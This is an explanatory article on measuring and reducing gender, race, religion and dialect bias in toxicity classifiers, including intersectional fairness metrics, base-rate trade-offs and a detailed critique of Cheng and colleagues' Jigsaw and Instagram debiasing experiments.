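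Kearns and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting violations by group size, which makes the measurement reliable without a large sample of every group but gives small groups weak protection. If harmless comments about one group make up 1% of the data, a false positive rate 50 percentage points above average gives a violation of 0.005. If they make up 20%, a rate 2.5 points above average gives the same violation. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, object that this weighting fails the minorities the measure should protect.

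Molina and Loiseau instead measure the largest ratio between any two combined groups, whatever their size, which makes sparse data a bigger obstacle. Even with 2.46 million records from the 1990 US census, some combinations of the protected attributes had no records with a given prediction, so they had to restrict each test to eight attributes. A common fix adds a small artificial count to every combination. In their tests with 2,000 records, the estimates then depended mostly on the size of that count and hardly at all on the data.

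They also worked out when separate checks on each identity would be enough. The combined unfairness can't exceed the sum of the single-identity figures if the identities are independent both in the data as a whole and among the comments that receive the same decision. The 20/4/4/20 pattern meets the first condition but not the second, because 83% of the flagged harmless comments about women mention Black people, compared with 17% of those about men. Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never meet both conditions. With two identities and a yes-or-no flag, both conditions can hold only if at most one of the identities affects how often the classifier flags a comment. The result therefore doesn't apply to a classifier that has both a gender bias and a race bias.

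Protecting combined groups helps single identities more reliably than the reverse. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proves that limiting the ratios between combined groups also protects each identity separately. The error rate for women, for example, is a weighted average of the rates for Black women and white women, so if all the combined groups have similar rates, women and men must too.

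When violations are weighted by group size, fairness for combined groups no longer guarantees fairness for single groups. Suppose harmless comments about Black women and about Black men each make up 5% of the data, and both have false positive rates 20 points above average. Each group has a violation of 0.01 (0.05 × 0.20) and passes a limit of 0.01, but Black people as a whole have a violation of 0.02 and fail. Sparse data can also undermine the guarantee, because a classifier that treats most combined groups equally may still treat the smallest ones badly on new cases. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) gives this as a reason to monitor both single and combined groups.

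### What a score for combined groups leaves out

A site that does measure combined groups would probably summarise them in a single score, which may mix up two situations that legal scholars distinguish. In one, a Black woman faces one disadvantage as a woman and another as a Black person, and the two add up. In the other, called intersectional discrimination, the disadvantage arises only from the combination. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) tested whether common metrics can distinguish the two. The distinction matters in law because, as they note, courts in the EU and the US often can't accommodate a claim that can't be split into separate grounds.

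They define the intersectional part as an interaction. In the notation used above for the four rates, it is *a* − *b* − *c* + *d*, which is zero when the effects of gender and race simply add up. Discrimination is purely intersectional if the interaction is not zero but the gender and race gaps are. One of the metrics they tested, demographic disparity, is 1 minus the lowest group's rate divided by the highest group's. Applied to false positive rates, it gives three very different classifiers the same score:

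| FPR for Black women, white women, Black men, white men | Gender gap | Race gap | Interaction | Disparity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 12, 12, 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 20, 4, 4, 20 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0.8 |
| 20, 4, 4, 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0.8 |

Debiasing for gender and race could in principle remove all the bias in the top row, but it would do nothing for the middle row, where there is no gap to close.

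Kanubala and Valera generated five sets of 10,000 artificial loan decisions: one without bias, one with a gender bias, one with separate gender and race biases, one with only an interaction between gender and race, and one with both the separate biases and the interaction. All four of their metrics were near zero on the unbiased data and rose when either the separate biases or the interaction was made stronger, so a high score alone doesn't show the cause.

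They also concluded that the metrics respond more strongly to separate biases than to interactions, but the evidence for this is weaker. The scores were higher on the data with separate biases, but there is no evidence that the two datasets were equally biased to begin with. Their interaction term also changes the outcome for only one of the four combined groups, as in the bottom row of the table. This shifts the averages for gender and race as well, so the data don't meet their own definition of purely intersectional discrimination. A check on gender alone would detect some of that bias but would miss the bias in the middle row completely. It therefore helps to look at the rates for each combined group before choosing a correction, if a site has enough comments to estimate them.

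### The limit set by base rates

The measures so far compare error rates. A moderator who reads flagged comments may care more about precision, the share of flags that are right. If groups have different base rates of toxicity, a classifier with equal error rates across groups can't also have equal precision unless it makes no false positives or catches no toxic comments.

Take the Jigsaw base rates of 22.8% for comments that mention Muslims and 9.1% for those that mention Christians, and suppose the classifier has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 30% for both. For every 10,000 comments about each group, the results are:

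| Comments that mention | Toxic | Toxic, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 2,280 | 1,596 | 386 | 81% |
| Christians | 910 | 637 | 455 | 58% |

FPED and FNED between these two groups are zero, but a flag is much less reliable for comments about Christians. A smaller share of those comments is toxic, so with equal error rates, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags they receive.

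Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, a study of tools that predict whether offenders will reoffend, expressed the relation in one equation. With *p* for the base rate and PPV for precision:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have different values of *p*, at least one of the other three quantities must differ. To raise precision to 81% for comments about Christians while still missing 30% of the toxic ones, the classifier would have to cut its FPR for that group from 5% to 1.7%. Harmless comments about Muslims would then be about three times as likely to be flagged as those about Christians.

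Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone picks a threshold. Their three requirements are that a score of 0.7, for example, means a 70% chance of being toxic in every group, that the average score of toxic comments is the same in every group, and that the average score of harmless comments is too. A classifier can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts perfectly. More data or a better training method can't remove this conflict as long as the classifier makes mistakes.

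The limit matters more for some identities than for others. With the same error rates as above, precision would differ by about 2 points between comments about men and women, and by about the same between comments about Black and white people, but by 22 points between comments about Muslims and Christians. The conflict would be hard to notice in a study of gender alone. Adding religion to the training objective brings in the identity for which equal error rates produce the largest gap in precision.

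### Which equality matters in moderation

Which of these equalities a site should want depends on what it does with flagged text and whom it most wants to protect, so math alone can't settle the choice.

If the software deletes flagged comments automatically, there is a strong case for equal false positive rates, because a harmless comment about Islam then has the same risk of deletion as one about Christianity. If human moderators review every flag, precision matters more, because it determines how much of their time goes to false alarms. Moderators might also start to dismiss flags on comments about Christians too quickly if they find that 42% of those flags are wrong, compared with only 19% for comments about Muslims.

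The false negative rate matters to people who read abuse about themselves, but equal rates don't mean equal exposure. In the example above, the classifier misses 684 toxic comments about Muslims and 273 about Christians for every 10,000 comments about each group. Bringing those numbers closer together would require a lower FNR for Muslims than for Christians, and that difference counts as bias under FNED.

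Total bias weighs a point of FPR the same as a point of FNR. In 10,000 comments about Muslims, one point of FPR is 77 wrongly flagged comments and one point of FNR is 23 missed toxic ones. The people who run a site may well think one missed threat does more harm than several wrongly deleted remarks, or the reverse, but total bias doesn't account for either view.

Another option is to flag the same share of comments about every group, which is known as demographic parity or statistical parity. This works poorly for toxicity classification when the share of toxic comments differs between groups. Suppose the site flags 15% of comments about Muslims and 15% of comments about Christians. Even a classifier that ranked every toxic comment above every harmless one would miss 34% of the toxic comments about Muslims, because 22.8% are toxic and it can flag only 15%. It would also have to flag 6.5%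 of the harmless comments about Christians to reach 15%.

The argument for demographic parity is stronger if the site's operators distrust the labels. Base rates and error rates both depend on what raters called toxic. If raters judged comments about Muslims too harshly, a classifier that copied them would have low, equal measured error rates and still delete harmless comments. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use toxicity labels. But it treats every difference in base rates as a mistake, including those that reflect real differences in abuse.

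### A method that corrects identities one after another

The clearest theoretical case for handling identities one at a time also uses demographic parity. In *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2024) showed how to correct a model's scores for one attribute, then the next, and reach the same fair result in any order.

Their method leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its scores afterwards. For a single attribute with two groups of equal size, it works like this:

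1. Find where a comment's score ranks within its own group. A comment about women might score 0.6, higher than 90% of comments about women.
2. Find the score at the same rank in the other group. The comment about men that ranks above 90% of comments about men might score 0.4.
3. Replace both scores with their average, 0.5. If the groups differ in size, weight the average by size.

After this step, both groups' scores have the same distribution, so any threshold flags the same share of each group. If the original scores are the best possible predictions, Hu and colleagues' adjustment adds the least to the model's squared error of any adjustment that makes the distributions equal.

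Order doesn't matter because an average of averages, with the right weights, is the overall average. The proof in the 2023 preprint of the paper corrects for one attribute separately within each group of the other. The numbers from the start of this section illustrate it if they stand for average scores in hundredths:

| Average score | Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
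| Before | 20 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| After correcting for gender within each race | 15 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| After then correcting for race | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The gender step leaves the race gap at 8 instead of doubling it, and the race step doesn't reopen the gender gap. Starting with race would give averages of 15, 15, 7 and 7, then 11 for everyone again. The order matters only if the site stops after the first step. With race first, the average for white women rises from 10 to 15 before it drops to 11. Hu and colleagues found a similar effect in census data on income, where women outside the minority racial group were worse off if the correction covered only race. In their artificial data, correcting two attributes made a third less fair until it was corrected too.

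Because each step works within the groups of the other attribute, the method also removes the 20/4/4/20 pattern. The gender step averages 20 and 4 within each race, giving 12 everywhere. But the method needs the score distribution of every combined group, so the shortage of data is a problem again. Hu and colleagues also give a formula for a step that uses only the groups of one attribute, but it could not change the 20/4/4/20 pattern. If Black women and white men have one distribution of scores and the other two groups have another, the overall distributions are already identical for comments about women and men, and for comments about the two races.

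The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The model produces a single numerical score, and no sizeable share of a group has exactly the same score. A plain yes-or-no flag doesn't qualify.
- The scores have a finite variance, which is always true of scores between 0 and 1.
- The site knows which group every new case belongs to, which Gencoglu's method doesn't require.
- Each case falls into exactly one group per attribute. Comments that mention both men and women, or neither, would need groups of their own.

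With real data, the result is close to the theory but not exact. Hu and colleagues used about 600,000 census records to predict whether people in ten US states earned more than $50,000. Their unfairness measure sums the largest differences in score distributions for each attribute. Correcting for gender and race reduced it from 0.354 to 0.009, while F1 fell from 0.753 to 0.73. A training method from the Fairlearn software package reached the same F1 but left unfairness at 0.207.

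Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues (2025), in *EquiPy*, a software package for the sequential method, followed each attribute through the steps in a model that predicts income:

| Unfairness | Ethnicity | Sex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.437 | 0.347 | 0.783 |
| After correcting for ethnicity | 0.047 | 0.338 | 0.384 |
| After then correcting for sex | 0.073 | 0.034 | 0.106 |

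Correcting for ethnicity removed almost 90% of the unfairness for ethnicity but almost none of the unfairness for sex, so half of the original total remained. Correcting for sex then undid a small part of the earlier gain, which the theory rules out. Errors in estimating the distributions could explain this, as could the package's formula for each step, which uses the groups of one attribute at a time.

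None of this carries over directly to false positive and false negative rates. Those rates have to be compared separately among harmless and toxic comments, and nobody knows which new comments are toxic when the correction is applied. Hu and colleagues leave equality of error rates as an open question, so a site that debiases its toxicity classifier for gender and then for race has no similar guarantee for these rates.

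## The Jigsaw experiment on gender, race and religion

Theory doesn't settle whether debiasing for gender helps or harms other groups, or whether constraining several identities together works better. Cheng and colleagues tested both questions on the Jigsaw comments in 2022. Debiasing for a single identity left a total bias of at least 80 points, while debiasing for gender, race and religion together left 31. But they calculated the two figures differently, which alone could account for most of the difference.

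### Eight versions of one classifier

Cheng and colleagues reused Gencoglu's code, network design and 403,957 comments, and kept the same tolerances of 2 points for false negatives and 3 for false positives. They used 70% of the comments for training, 15% for choosing which version of each network to keep, and 15% for testing.

They trained one classifier without constraints (the baseline), three with constraints on a single identity, three with constraints on a pair of identities, and one with constraints on all three. Each training run made 25 passes through the data, a third as many as Gencoglu's. They ran everything five times and reported the averages, but not how much the five runs differed. The table gives bias in percentage points:

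| Constraints on | Gender | Race | Religion | Total | Each group compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 10.36 | 65.98 | 41.16 | 117.50 | All comments |
| Gender | 5.53 | 47.79 | 26.54 | 79.86 | All comments |
| Race | 7.78 | 39.58 | 34.95 | 82.31 | All comments |
| Religion | 11.26 | 66.53 | 26.41 | 104.20 | All comments |
| Gender and race | 6.98 | 8.28 | 22.13 | 37.40 | Its own identity |
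| Gender and religion | 6.13 | 5.97 | 22.88 | 34.98 | Its own identity |
| Race and religion | 4.44 | 5.98 | 22.37 | 32.79 | Its own identity |
| All three | 5.65 | 4.72 | 20.29 | 30.65 | Its own identity |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that biases are positively correlated, meaning that reducing one tends to reduce the others. Their best example is the gender-only classifier, whose total bias is 38 points below the baseline's. Race and religion, which its training didn't constrain, account for 87% of that drop. It did about as well on religion as the classifier trained for religion. They also conclude that joint training removes the most bias, because its total of 30.65 is far below those of all three single-identity classifiers.

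To explain the correlation, they point to research in social psychology on "generalized prejudice", the tendency of people who look down on one group to look down on others. In one analysis they cite, a single common factor accounted for 50% to 60% of the variation in prejudice. However, people's attitudes can affect a classifier only through the comments they write and the labels they assign, and the experiment didn't examine whether this happened. A simpler possibility is that the constraints made the classifier flag fewer comments of every kind, which would shrink several gaps at once.

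### Two measures in one table

In the last column of the table, Cheng and colleagues used the overall comparison for the baseline and the single-identity classifiers, and the within-identity comparison for the other four. They explain that they considered the overall comparison unsuitable for several biases at once. But they never scored the baseline or the single-identity classifiers on the within-identity measure, so the column's top half can't be compared with its bottom half. The same decisions can score 38 points on one measure and 2 on the other, as the invented example of two racial groups showed.

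Race accounts for most of the apparent gain. The total for all three identities is 49 points lower than the total for gender alone, and 43 of those points come from race. Another 6 come from religion, and the joint classifier scores slightly worse on gender.

The classifier trained for gender and religion scored 5.97 on race, even though its training did not constrain race. The classifier trained specifically for race scored 39.58. The within-identity measure probably gives low scores for race whether or not training constrains it, so the gap doesn't show that constraining gender and religion reduces racial bias more than constraining race itself.

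The three pairs support this explanation, since Cheng and colleagues scored all of them in the same way:

| Identity | Score in the pair that left it out | Scores in the pairs that included it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4.44 | 6.13 and 6.98 |
| Race | 5.97 | 5.98 and 8.28 |
| Religion | 22.13 | 22.37 and 22.88 |

Each identity has its lowest score when the other two are constrained and it is not. Some of these differences are tiny, but constraining an identity should have lowered its score. Perhaps the gaps within each identity were already small before debiasing, or perhaps constraining any two identities helps the third so much that constraining it too adds nothing. A within-identity score for the baseline would show which explanation is right.

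For gender, the two halves of the table can be compared despite the mismatch. Gender has only two groups here, so any reference rate between their error rates gives the same sum, and a reference rate outside that range gives a larger one. A classifier's gender score therefore can't be higher on the within-identity measure than on the overall measure.

So the gender-only classifier would score at most 5.53 on the within-identity measure, slightly better than the joint classifier's 5.65. The baseline would score at most 10.36, which means joint training removed at most 4.7 points of gender bias. For race, the same reasoning only places the race-only classifier's score somewhere between 0 and 39.58.

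### What classifiers score without debiasing

Other researchers have published error rates for toxicity classifiers that they didn't debias by identity, which suggest what the baseline might have scored. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for machine-learning models, includes 450,000 comments from Civil Comments. One of its classifiers learned to balance its errors on toxic and harmless comments without group labels.

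That classifier wrongly flagged 27.8% of harmless comments that mention Black people and 26.6% of those that mention white people. The rates were 11.6% for men and 10.0% for women. If the classifier missed a quarter of the toxic comments, and toxic comments were as common as in the Jigsaw subset, its average accuracy of 90.2% implies an overall false positive rate of about 8%. The false positive part of its race bias would then be about 39 points on the overall comparison but 1.2 points on the within-identity comparison. These figures are almost the same as those in the invented example.

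Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measured bias within each identity directly, comparing each group with the average for its identity. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two pre-trained language models, on comments about gender, race and religion. The next table compares the results without debiasing with those of Cheng and colleagues' joint classifier, all on the within-identity comparison:

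| Classifier | Gender | Race | Religion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WILDS*, not debiased by identity | 3.0 | 2.0 | 16.2 | 21.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, BERT, not debiased | 1.9 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 42.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, RoBERTa, not debiased | 7.3 | 3.1 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues, joint debiasing | 5.7 | 4.7 | 20.3 | 30.7 |

None of the classifiers without debiasing has a race score close to 65.98, the baseline's score on the overall comparison. One of them has a lower total than the joint classifier. Joint training removed about a third of the bias if Cheng and colleagues' baseline resembled the RoBERTa classifier, but it left the bias unchanged or increased it if the baseline resembled the WILDS classifier.

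These comparisons are rough because the WILDS classifier has a different design and its third religious group combines Jewish people with several other faiths and atheists. The figures in its row also come from error rates averaged over five runs. Gaps that point in opposite directions in different runs offset each other in those averages, so the true average total is probably higher.

By contrast, Wang and colleagues' small test sets inflate the gaps. They tested on 200 comments for each religious group. At the Jigsaw base rate, only about 18 of the 200 comments about Christians would be toxic, so missing one more would raise the false negative rate by more than 5 points. Their results also vary with the training data. BERT's race score was 14.3 after training on all three identities but 1.3 after training on comments about race alone. When they trained a separate classifier for each identity,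 the totals were about 34 for BERT and 70 for RoBERTa.

### What the comparable rows show

The top four rows of Cheng and colleagues' table use the same measure, so comparing them shows how debiasing for one identity affects bias on the others. Training for gender reduced bias on race by 18 points and on religion by 15. Training for race reduced bias on gender by 3 points and on religion by 6. But training for religion slightly increased bias on the other two, from 10.36 to 11.26 for gender and from 65.98 to 66.53 for race. These increases are too small to establish real harm unless we know how much results varied between runs, but they give no sign of a benefit. The positive correlation therefore appears in four of the six cases.

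The top rows also show that the method largely failed on race, even when race was the only identity constrained. The race-only classifier scored 39.58 points on the measure its constraints used, while a classifier that met its limits would score below 10. The religion-only classifier scored 26.41, while meeting its limits would require a score below 15. Of the three, only the gender-only classifier may have met its limits on the test data.

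In the bottom half, all three classifiers with constraints on religion still scored above 20 on it, so they too missed their limits on average. Religion makes up two-thirds of the joint classifier's total bias, and its groups also have the most varied base rates of the three identities.

The bottom four rows also share a measure, and they show a small advantage for constraining three identities instead of two. The joint classifier's total is 2.1 points below the best pair's and 6.8 below the worst's. It scores lower than every pair on both race and religion. On gender, though, the classifier constrained only for race and religion did better, scoring 4.44 against the joint classifier's 5.65.

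Differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The test set contains roughly 700 toxic comments that mention Black people and 1,050 that mention white people. With samples of that size, even a classifier that treated both groups identically would typically get a race score of 2 or 3 points. Repeating the training doesn't remove this error if every run is tested on the same comments.

A comparison with the original gender experiment suggests how much results can vary between studies that use the same code and data. Gencoglu reported that gender constraints reduced total bias by 79%, from 14.7 to 3.1 points. In Cheng and colleagues' rerun, they reduced it by 47%, from 10.4 to 5.5. The shorter training may explain part of the difference. The two results for the gender-constrained classifier differ by 2.4 points, which is more than the joint classifier's lead over the best pair.

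The rule for choosing which version of a network to keep may also have affected the scores. Cheng and colleagues found that F1 and total bias tended to rise together during the joint classifier's training. Since they kept the version with the highest F1, they may have passed over versions with less bias.

### Comments that mention men and a racial group

The constraints don't cover combined groups, so Cheng and colleagues separately checked comments that mention both men and Black people, and comments that mention both men and white people. On each combination, the joint classifier had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate than on comments that mention men, Black people or white people as single groups. It was more likely to flag the combined-group comments, whether or not they were toxic.

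Comments in the two combined groups are also more often toxic than those in the single groups. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned this difference and exaggerated it, much as earlier classifiers had done with the word "gay".

The errors fit a simple explanation, in which each group that a comment mentions raises its score a little, so comments that mention two groups are flagged most. They don't follow the 20/4/4/20 pattern, in which a classifier over-flags one of these two combinations and not the other. Cheng and colleagues didn't report the rates for comments that mention women and a racial group, which are needed to confirm that explanation. They also didn't report the baseline's rates for the combined groups, so joint training may have made this problem worse, reduced it or left it unchanged.

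*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) found a similar weakness in Civil Comments classifiers trained with other methods. The researchers first measured accuracy separately on toxic and harmless comments about each of eight groups, or 16 sets in all. They then added sets for every pair of groups, such as harmless comments that mention both women and Black people, bringing the total to 72. Every method's lowest accuracy on any set then fell, including that of a method that had used the labels for all eight groups in training.

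The lowest accuracy was likely to fall anyway. The 72 sets include the original 16, so it could only drop or stay the same, and small sets often produce extreme rates by chance. *WILDS* warns that these data contain too few comments in combined groups to estimate accuracy on those groups well.

### The rerun that would settle the comparison

The first step would need no new training if Cheng and colleagues still have their classifiers' predictions. With both error rates for each group, each identity and the whole test set, they could score all eight classifiers on both measures. These scores would show whether the joint classifier has less bias than the single-identity classifiers, and how much less it has than the baseline.

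The comparison would not show whether covering more identities caused the difference, because Cheng and colleagues also changed the constraints. The single-identity constraints compared each group with all comments, while the constraints for two or three identities compared each group with comments about the same identity (gender, race or religion). The race-only classifier therefore had to bring its error rates on comments about both racial groups close to the overall rates, which is much harder than bringing them close to each other.

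A full rerun would separate the two changes. It would train a classifier with each kind of constraint for all seven combinations of one, two or three identities. With the baseline, that makes 15 classifiers, or 75 runs at five runs each. The rerun would need only modest compute, because training adjusts only the small network.

The most informative comparison would be between the joint classifier and single-identity classifiers that also compare each group only with its own identity. If the joint classifier's total were lower by more than the variation between runs, the difference would be due to joint training. If the totals were similar, the advantage in the original table would come from the choice of reference rate.

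Nobody appears to have published such a rerun, and Cheng and colleagues don't seem to have revised the paper since they posted it in May 2022. The closest work is a related experiment that shares two of the paper's authors. In *Bias Mitigation for Toxicity Detection via Sequential Decisions* (July 2022), Cheng, Mosallanezhad and colleagues report the overall comparison alongside one between every pair of groups within an identity. They warn that when a study covers several biases, the overall comparison can cancel out differences between them. But they used a different training method, so their results can't fill the gap in the earlier table.

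## The experiment that judges a comment or a thread as it unfolds

The classifiers described so far score a comment once, after it is complete. In their second experiment of 2022, Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to make a new prediction after every word of a Jigsaw comment, or after every comment in an Instagram thread, while reducing two biases at once. Training for both biases together produced the lowest total bias on both datasets. But on each dataset, a classifier trained to reduce only one bias came within 3 points of that total when it also compared groups in pairs.

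### Training by reward

The method starts from a hierarchical attention network, a classifier that learns how much weight to give each word in a comment and each comment in a thread. After training it in the usual way, Cheng and colleagues retrained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gets a score, called the reward, for each one. For a Jigsaw comment, training works like this:

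1. The software picks a comment at random and shows the network the first word.
2. The network estimates the probability that the comment is toxic. The software draws a verdict at random using that probability, so training sometimes tries out the less likely answer.
3. The software calculates the reward from the prediction loss and from each group's error rates, which it measures on part of the training data.
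4. It adjusts the network to make verdicts with poor rewards less likely.
5. It reveals the next word and repeats the process.

The reward at step *t* is:

$$r_t = -\,\ell_t - \sum_i \alpha_i\, b_{i,t}$$

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, $b_i$ is the bias for identity *i* (the gaps in false positive rate plus the gaps in false negative rate), and $\alpha_i$ is the weight on that bias. Suppose the loss is 0.40, the gender bias is 0.20 and the race bias is 0.50, with both weights at 0.5. The reward is −0.40 − 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.75. A network with a loss of 0.45 but biases of 0.10 and 0.20 would get −0.60, so training would favor it.

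Unlike Gencoglu's constraints, the reward has no tolerance, so every gap lowers it. A large enough gain in accuracy can still offset a wider gap. Cheng and colleagues fixed the weights at 0.5 for every bias.

*Mitigating Bias in Session-based Cyberbullying Detection* (Cheng, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2021) had already used this kind of training without the joint reward. The 2022 experiment's two main baselines are that older version and Gencoglu's constraint method. Each is trained for one bias at a time and uses the same attention network as the joint classifier.

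### Comparing groups in pairs

Cheng and colleagues trained one joint classifier with the overall comparison in its reward and another with a pairwise comparison, which adds up the differences between every two groups of the same identity:

$$\text{FPED}_P = \sum_{j<k} |\text{FPR}_j - \text{FPR}_k| \qquad \text{FNED}_P = \sum_{j<k} |\text{FNR}_j - \text{FNR}_k|$$

For example, if the false positive rates are 5% for Christians, 10% for Jewish people and 20% for Muslims, the differences between pairs of groups are 5, 10 and 15 points, which add up to 30. For the same rates, the differences between each group and the plain average of the three add up to 16.7 points.

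The term "pairwise comparison" comes from Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021). In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, they reviewed 146 papers and sorted the bias measures they found into a few general types. The overall comparison is one form of their "background comparison". They recommend dividing a pairwise sum by the number of pairs, since three groups make three pairs but five groups make ten. Cheng and colleagues' formulas for measuring bias leave out this division.

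The two classifiers' rewards also differ in scale. In the published formulas, the pairwise reward divides the gaps by a count of comments or threads, but the overall reward doesn't, so a weight of 0.5 doesn't affect both classifiers equally.

### Jigsaw comments with a default gender and race

The Jigsaw part of the experiment uses 60,766 comments, with three gender groups (female, male and other) and five racial groups (Black, white, Asian, Latino and other). The group sizes look wrong when set beside the larger Jigsaw subset that Cheng and colleagues used to study gender, race and religion:

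| Group | Share of comments here | Base rate here | Share in the larger subset | Base rate in the larger subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 83.1% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Female | 12.9% | 14.5% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Black | 88.0% | 10.4% | 3.7% | 31.4% |
| White | 5.9% | 24.7% | 6.2% | 28.1% |

The figures for women and white people nearly match, but those for men and Black people are far apart. The most likely explanation is that the software counted every comment without a gender label as male and every comment without a race label as Black. That would also explain why the base rate for Black people fell from 31.4% to just below the average for all comments. If so, the "race bias" in this experiment is mostly a comparison between comments that mention no race and comments that mention white, Asian or Latino people, and is a poor measure of how the classifier treats comments about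 Black people.

Because the default also puts every comment in one gender group and one racial group, the overall error rate equals the rate for each identity as a whole. A classifier that over-flags all mentions of race equally therefore can't score 38 points on one comparison and 2 on the other, as it could in the earlier example. Both comparisons give zero if all groups have the same error rates, and otherwise they differ only in how they add up the gaps.

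### Instagram threads with swear words and dialects

The other dataset contains 2,218 Instagram threads, each an image with the comments below it. Threads labelled as cyberbullying count as toxic. *Detection of Cyberbullying Incidents on the Instagram Social Network* (Hosseinmardi, Mattson and colleagues, 2015) describes a smaller collection of 998 threads. Each had at least 15 comments, and more than 40% of other people's comments contained a negative word. Five crowd workers judged whether each thread showed repeated aggression against someone who couldn't easily defend themselves. Despite the many negative words, a majority of the workers did not find bullying in about 48% of the threads.

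These threads have no identity labels, so Cheng and colleagues used swear words and dialect instead, although swear words are not a social identity. They measure bias as the difference in error rates between threads with and without words from a fixed list. By that list, 65% of threads contain no swear words. *ID-XCB* (Yi and Zubiaga, 2024) used a longer list of 535 words on the same number of Instagram threads and found that fewer than 3% contained none of them.

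Dialect is closer to an identity, but it describes how people write, not whom they mention. Cheng and colleagues inferred it from word lists by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016). *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* matched 59 million tweets from 2013 to the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods they came from, and estimated which words go with African-American, white, Hispanic and Asian populations. The Asian category was partly a catch-all for Spanish and other foreign words, so Blodgett and colleagues relied only on the African-American and white categories, whereas Cheng and colleagues used all four. They also gave each thread a single dialect, although several people may have written in it. Only 28 threads count as Asian dialect and none of them is toxic, so this group has no false negative rate.

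### Results on Jigsaw

The table gives bias in percentage points, with the two error rates separated for race. "Constraints" means Gencoglu's method and "reward" means reinforcement learning.

| Trained for | Method | Comparison in training | Gender | Race, FPED | Race, FNED | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | – | 24.4 | 29.4 | 40.6 | 94.4 |
| Gender | Constraints | Overall | 6.1 | 19.4 | 69.2 | 94.7 |
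| Race | Constraints | Overall | 18.6 | 16.7 | 37.2 | 72.6 |
| Gender | Constraints | Pairwise | 5.3 | 18.6 | 43.2 | 67.2 |
| Race | Constraints | Pairwise | 18.5 | 11.4 | 18.4 | 48.2 |
| Gender | Reward | Overall | 20.5 | 28.6 | 41.7 | 90.8 |
| Race | Reward | Overall | 25.6 | 17.9 | 24.3 | 67.8 |
| Both | Reward | Overall | 12.8 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 52.3 |
| Both | Reward | Pairwise | 12.9 | 12.0 | 21.1 | 46.0 |

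Cheng and colleagues report a total of 62.6 for the race-only classifier with the overall comparison, but its parts add up to 72.6. They also scored Perspective, but the table omits it because their published results for it on Jigsaw are inconsistent. A precision of 57% and a recall of 31% would imply an accuracy of about 90%, not the 48% they report.

The gender-only classifier in the second row is the clearest case so far of debiasing for one identity without reducing total bias. It cut gender bias by 18 points, but race bias rose by almost 19 and cancelled the gain. The false negative part of race bias rose from 40.6 to 69.2, while the false positive part fell by 10 points. In the other Jigsaw experiment, training for gender with the same kind of constraint reduced race bias by 18 points. The two experiments used different networks and very different racial groups, so a site can't predict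 from them whether debiasing for gender will raise or lower race bias.

The joint pairwise classifier has the lowest total bias across gender and race, less than half that of the uncorrected network, but it doesn't have the lowest bias on either identity. Its gender bias is 12.9 points, compared with 5.3 for the gender-only pairwise classifier, and its race bias is 33.1, compared with 29.8 for the race-only one. Its total is lower because each single-identity classifier does poorly on the other identity. The gender-only classifier has a race bias of 61.8 points, and the race-only classifier has a gender bias of 18.5. A site concerned mainly with gender bias would do better with the gender-only classifier.

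### Results on Instagram

| Trained for | Method | Comparison in training | Swear words | Dialect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | – | 7.8 | 86.7 | 94.5 |
| Swear words | Constraints | Overall | 8.6 | 82.3 | 90.9 |
| Dialect | Constraints | Overall | 10.6 | 29.0 | 39.6 |
| Swear words | Constraints | Pairwise | 7.4 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Dialect | Constraints | Pairwise | 7.8 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
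| Swear words | Reward | Overall | 18.9 | 34.7 | 53.7 |
| Dialect | Reward | Overall | 20.3 | 26.8 | 47.1 |
| Both | Reward | Overall | 15.4 | 30.7 | 46.1 |
| Both | Reward | Pairwise | 6.8 | 23.8 | 30.5 |

(The printed total for the second row is 88.9, but again the parts add up to more.)

Dialect accounts for more than 90% of the original bias, so the totals depend almost entirely on it. Joint training gives a slightly lower total than dialect-only training, 30.5 compared with 31.0. The original swear-word bias was small, and the older reward method more than doubled it, even when Cheng and colleagues trained the method to reduce that bias. They write that training this method for dialect greatly reduced swear-word bias. That may be true of the chart they cite, but in their results table swear-word bias rises from 7.8 to 20.3.

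Yi and Zubiaga later retested the older method on threads from Instagram and the video app Vine, adding up the bias for each swear word to get a total. When they trained and tested it on the same platform, the total bias fell in all four tests, by between 4.5% and 46%, though the part of the total due to false positives rose in three. When they trained it on one platform and tested it on the other, the total fell in two of four tests, stayed the same in one and doubled in one.

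The two tables list twelve classifiers, each trained to reduce a single bias. The other bias also fell in six of them, and rose or barely changed in the rest. Cheng and colleagues conclude that biases are correlated, but they count changes in both directions as support, so a site can't use the finding to predict whether reducing one bias will lower or raise the other.

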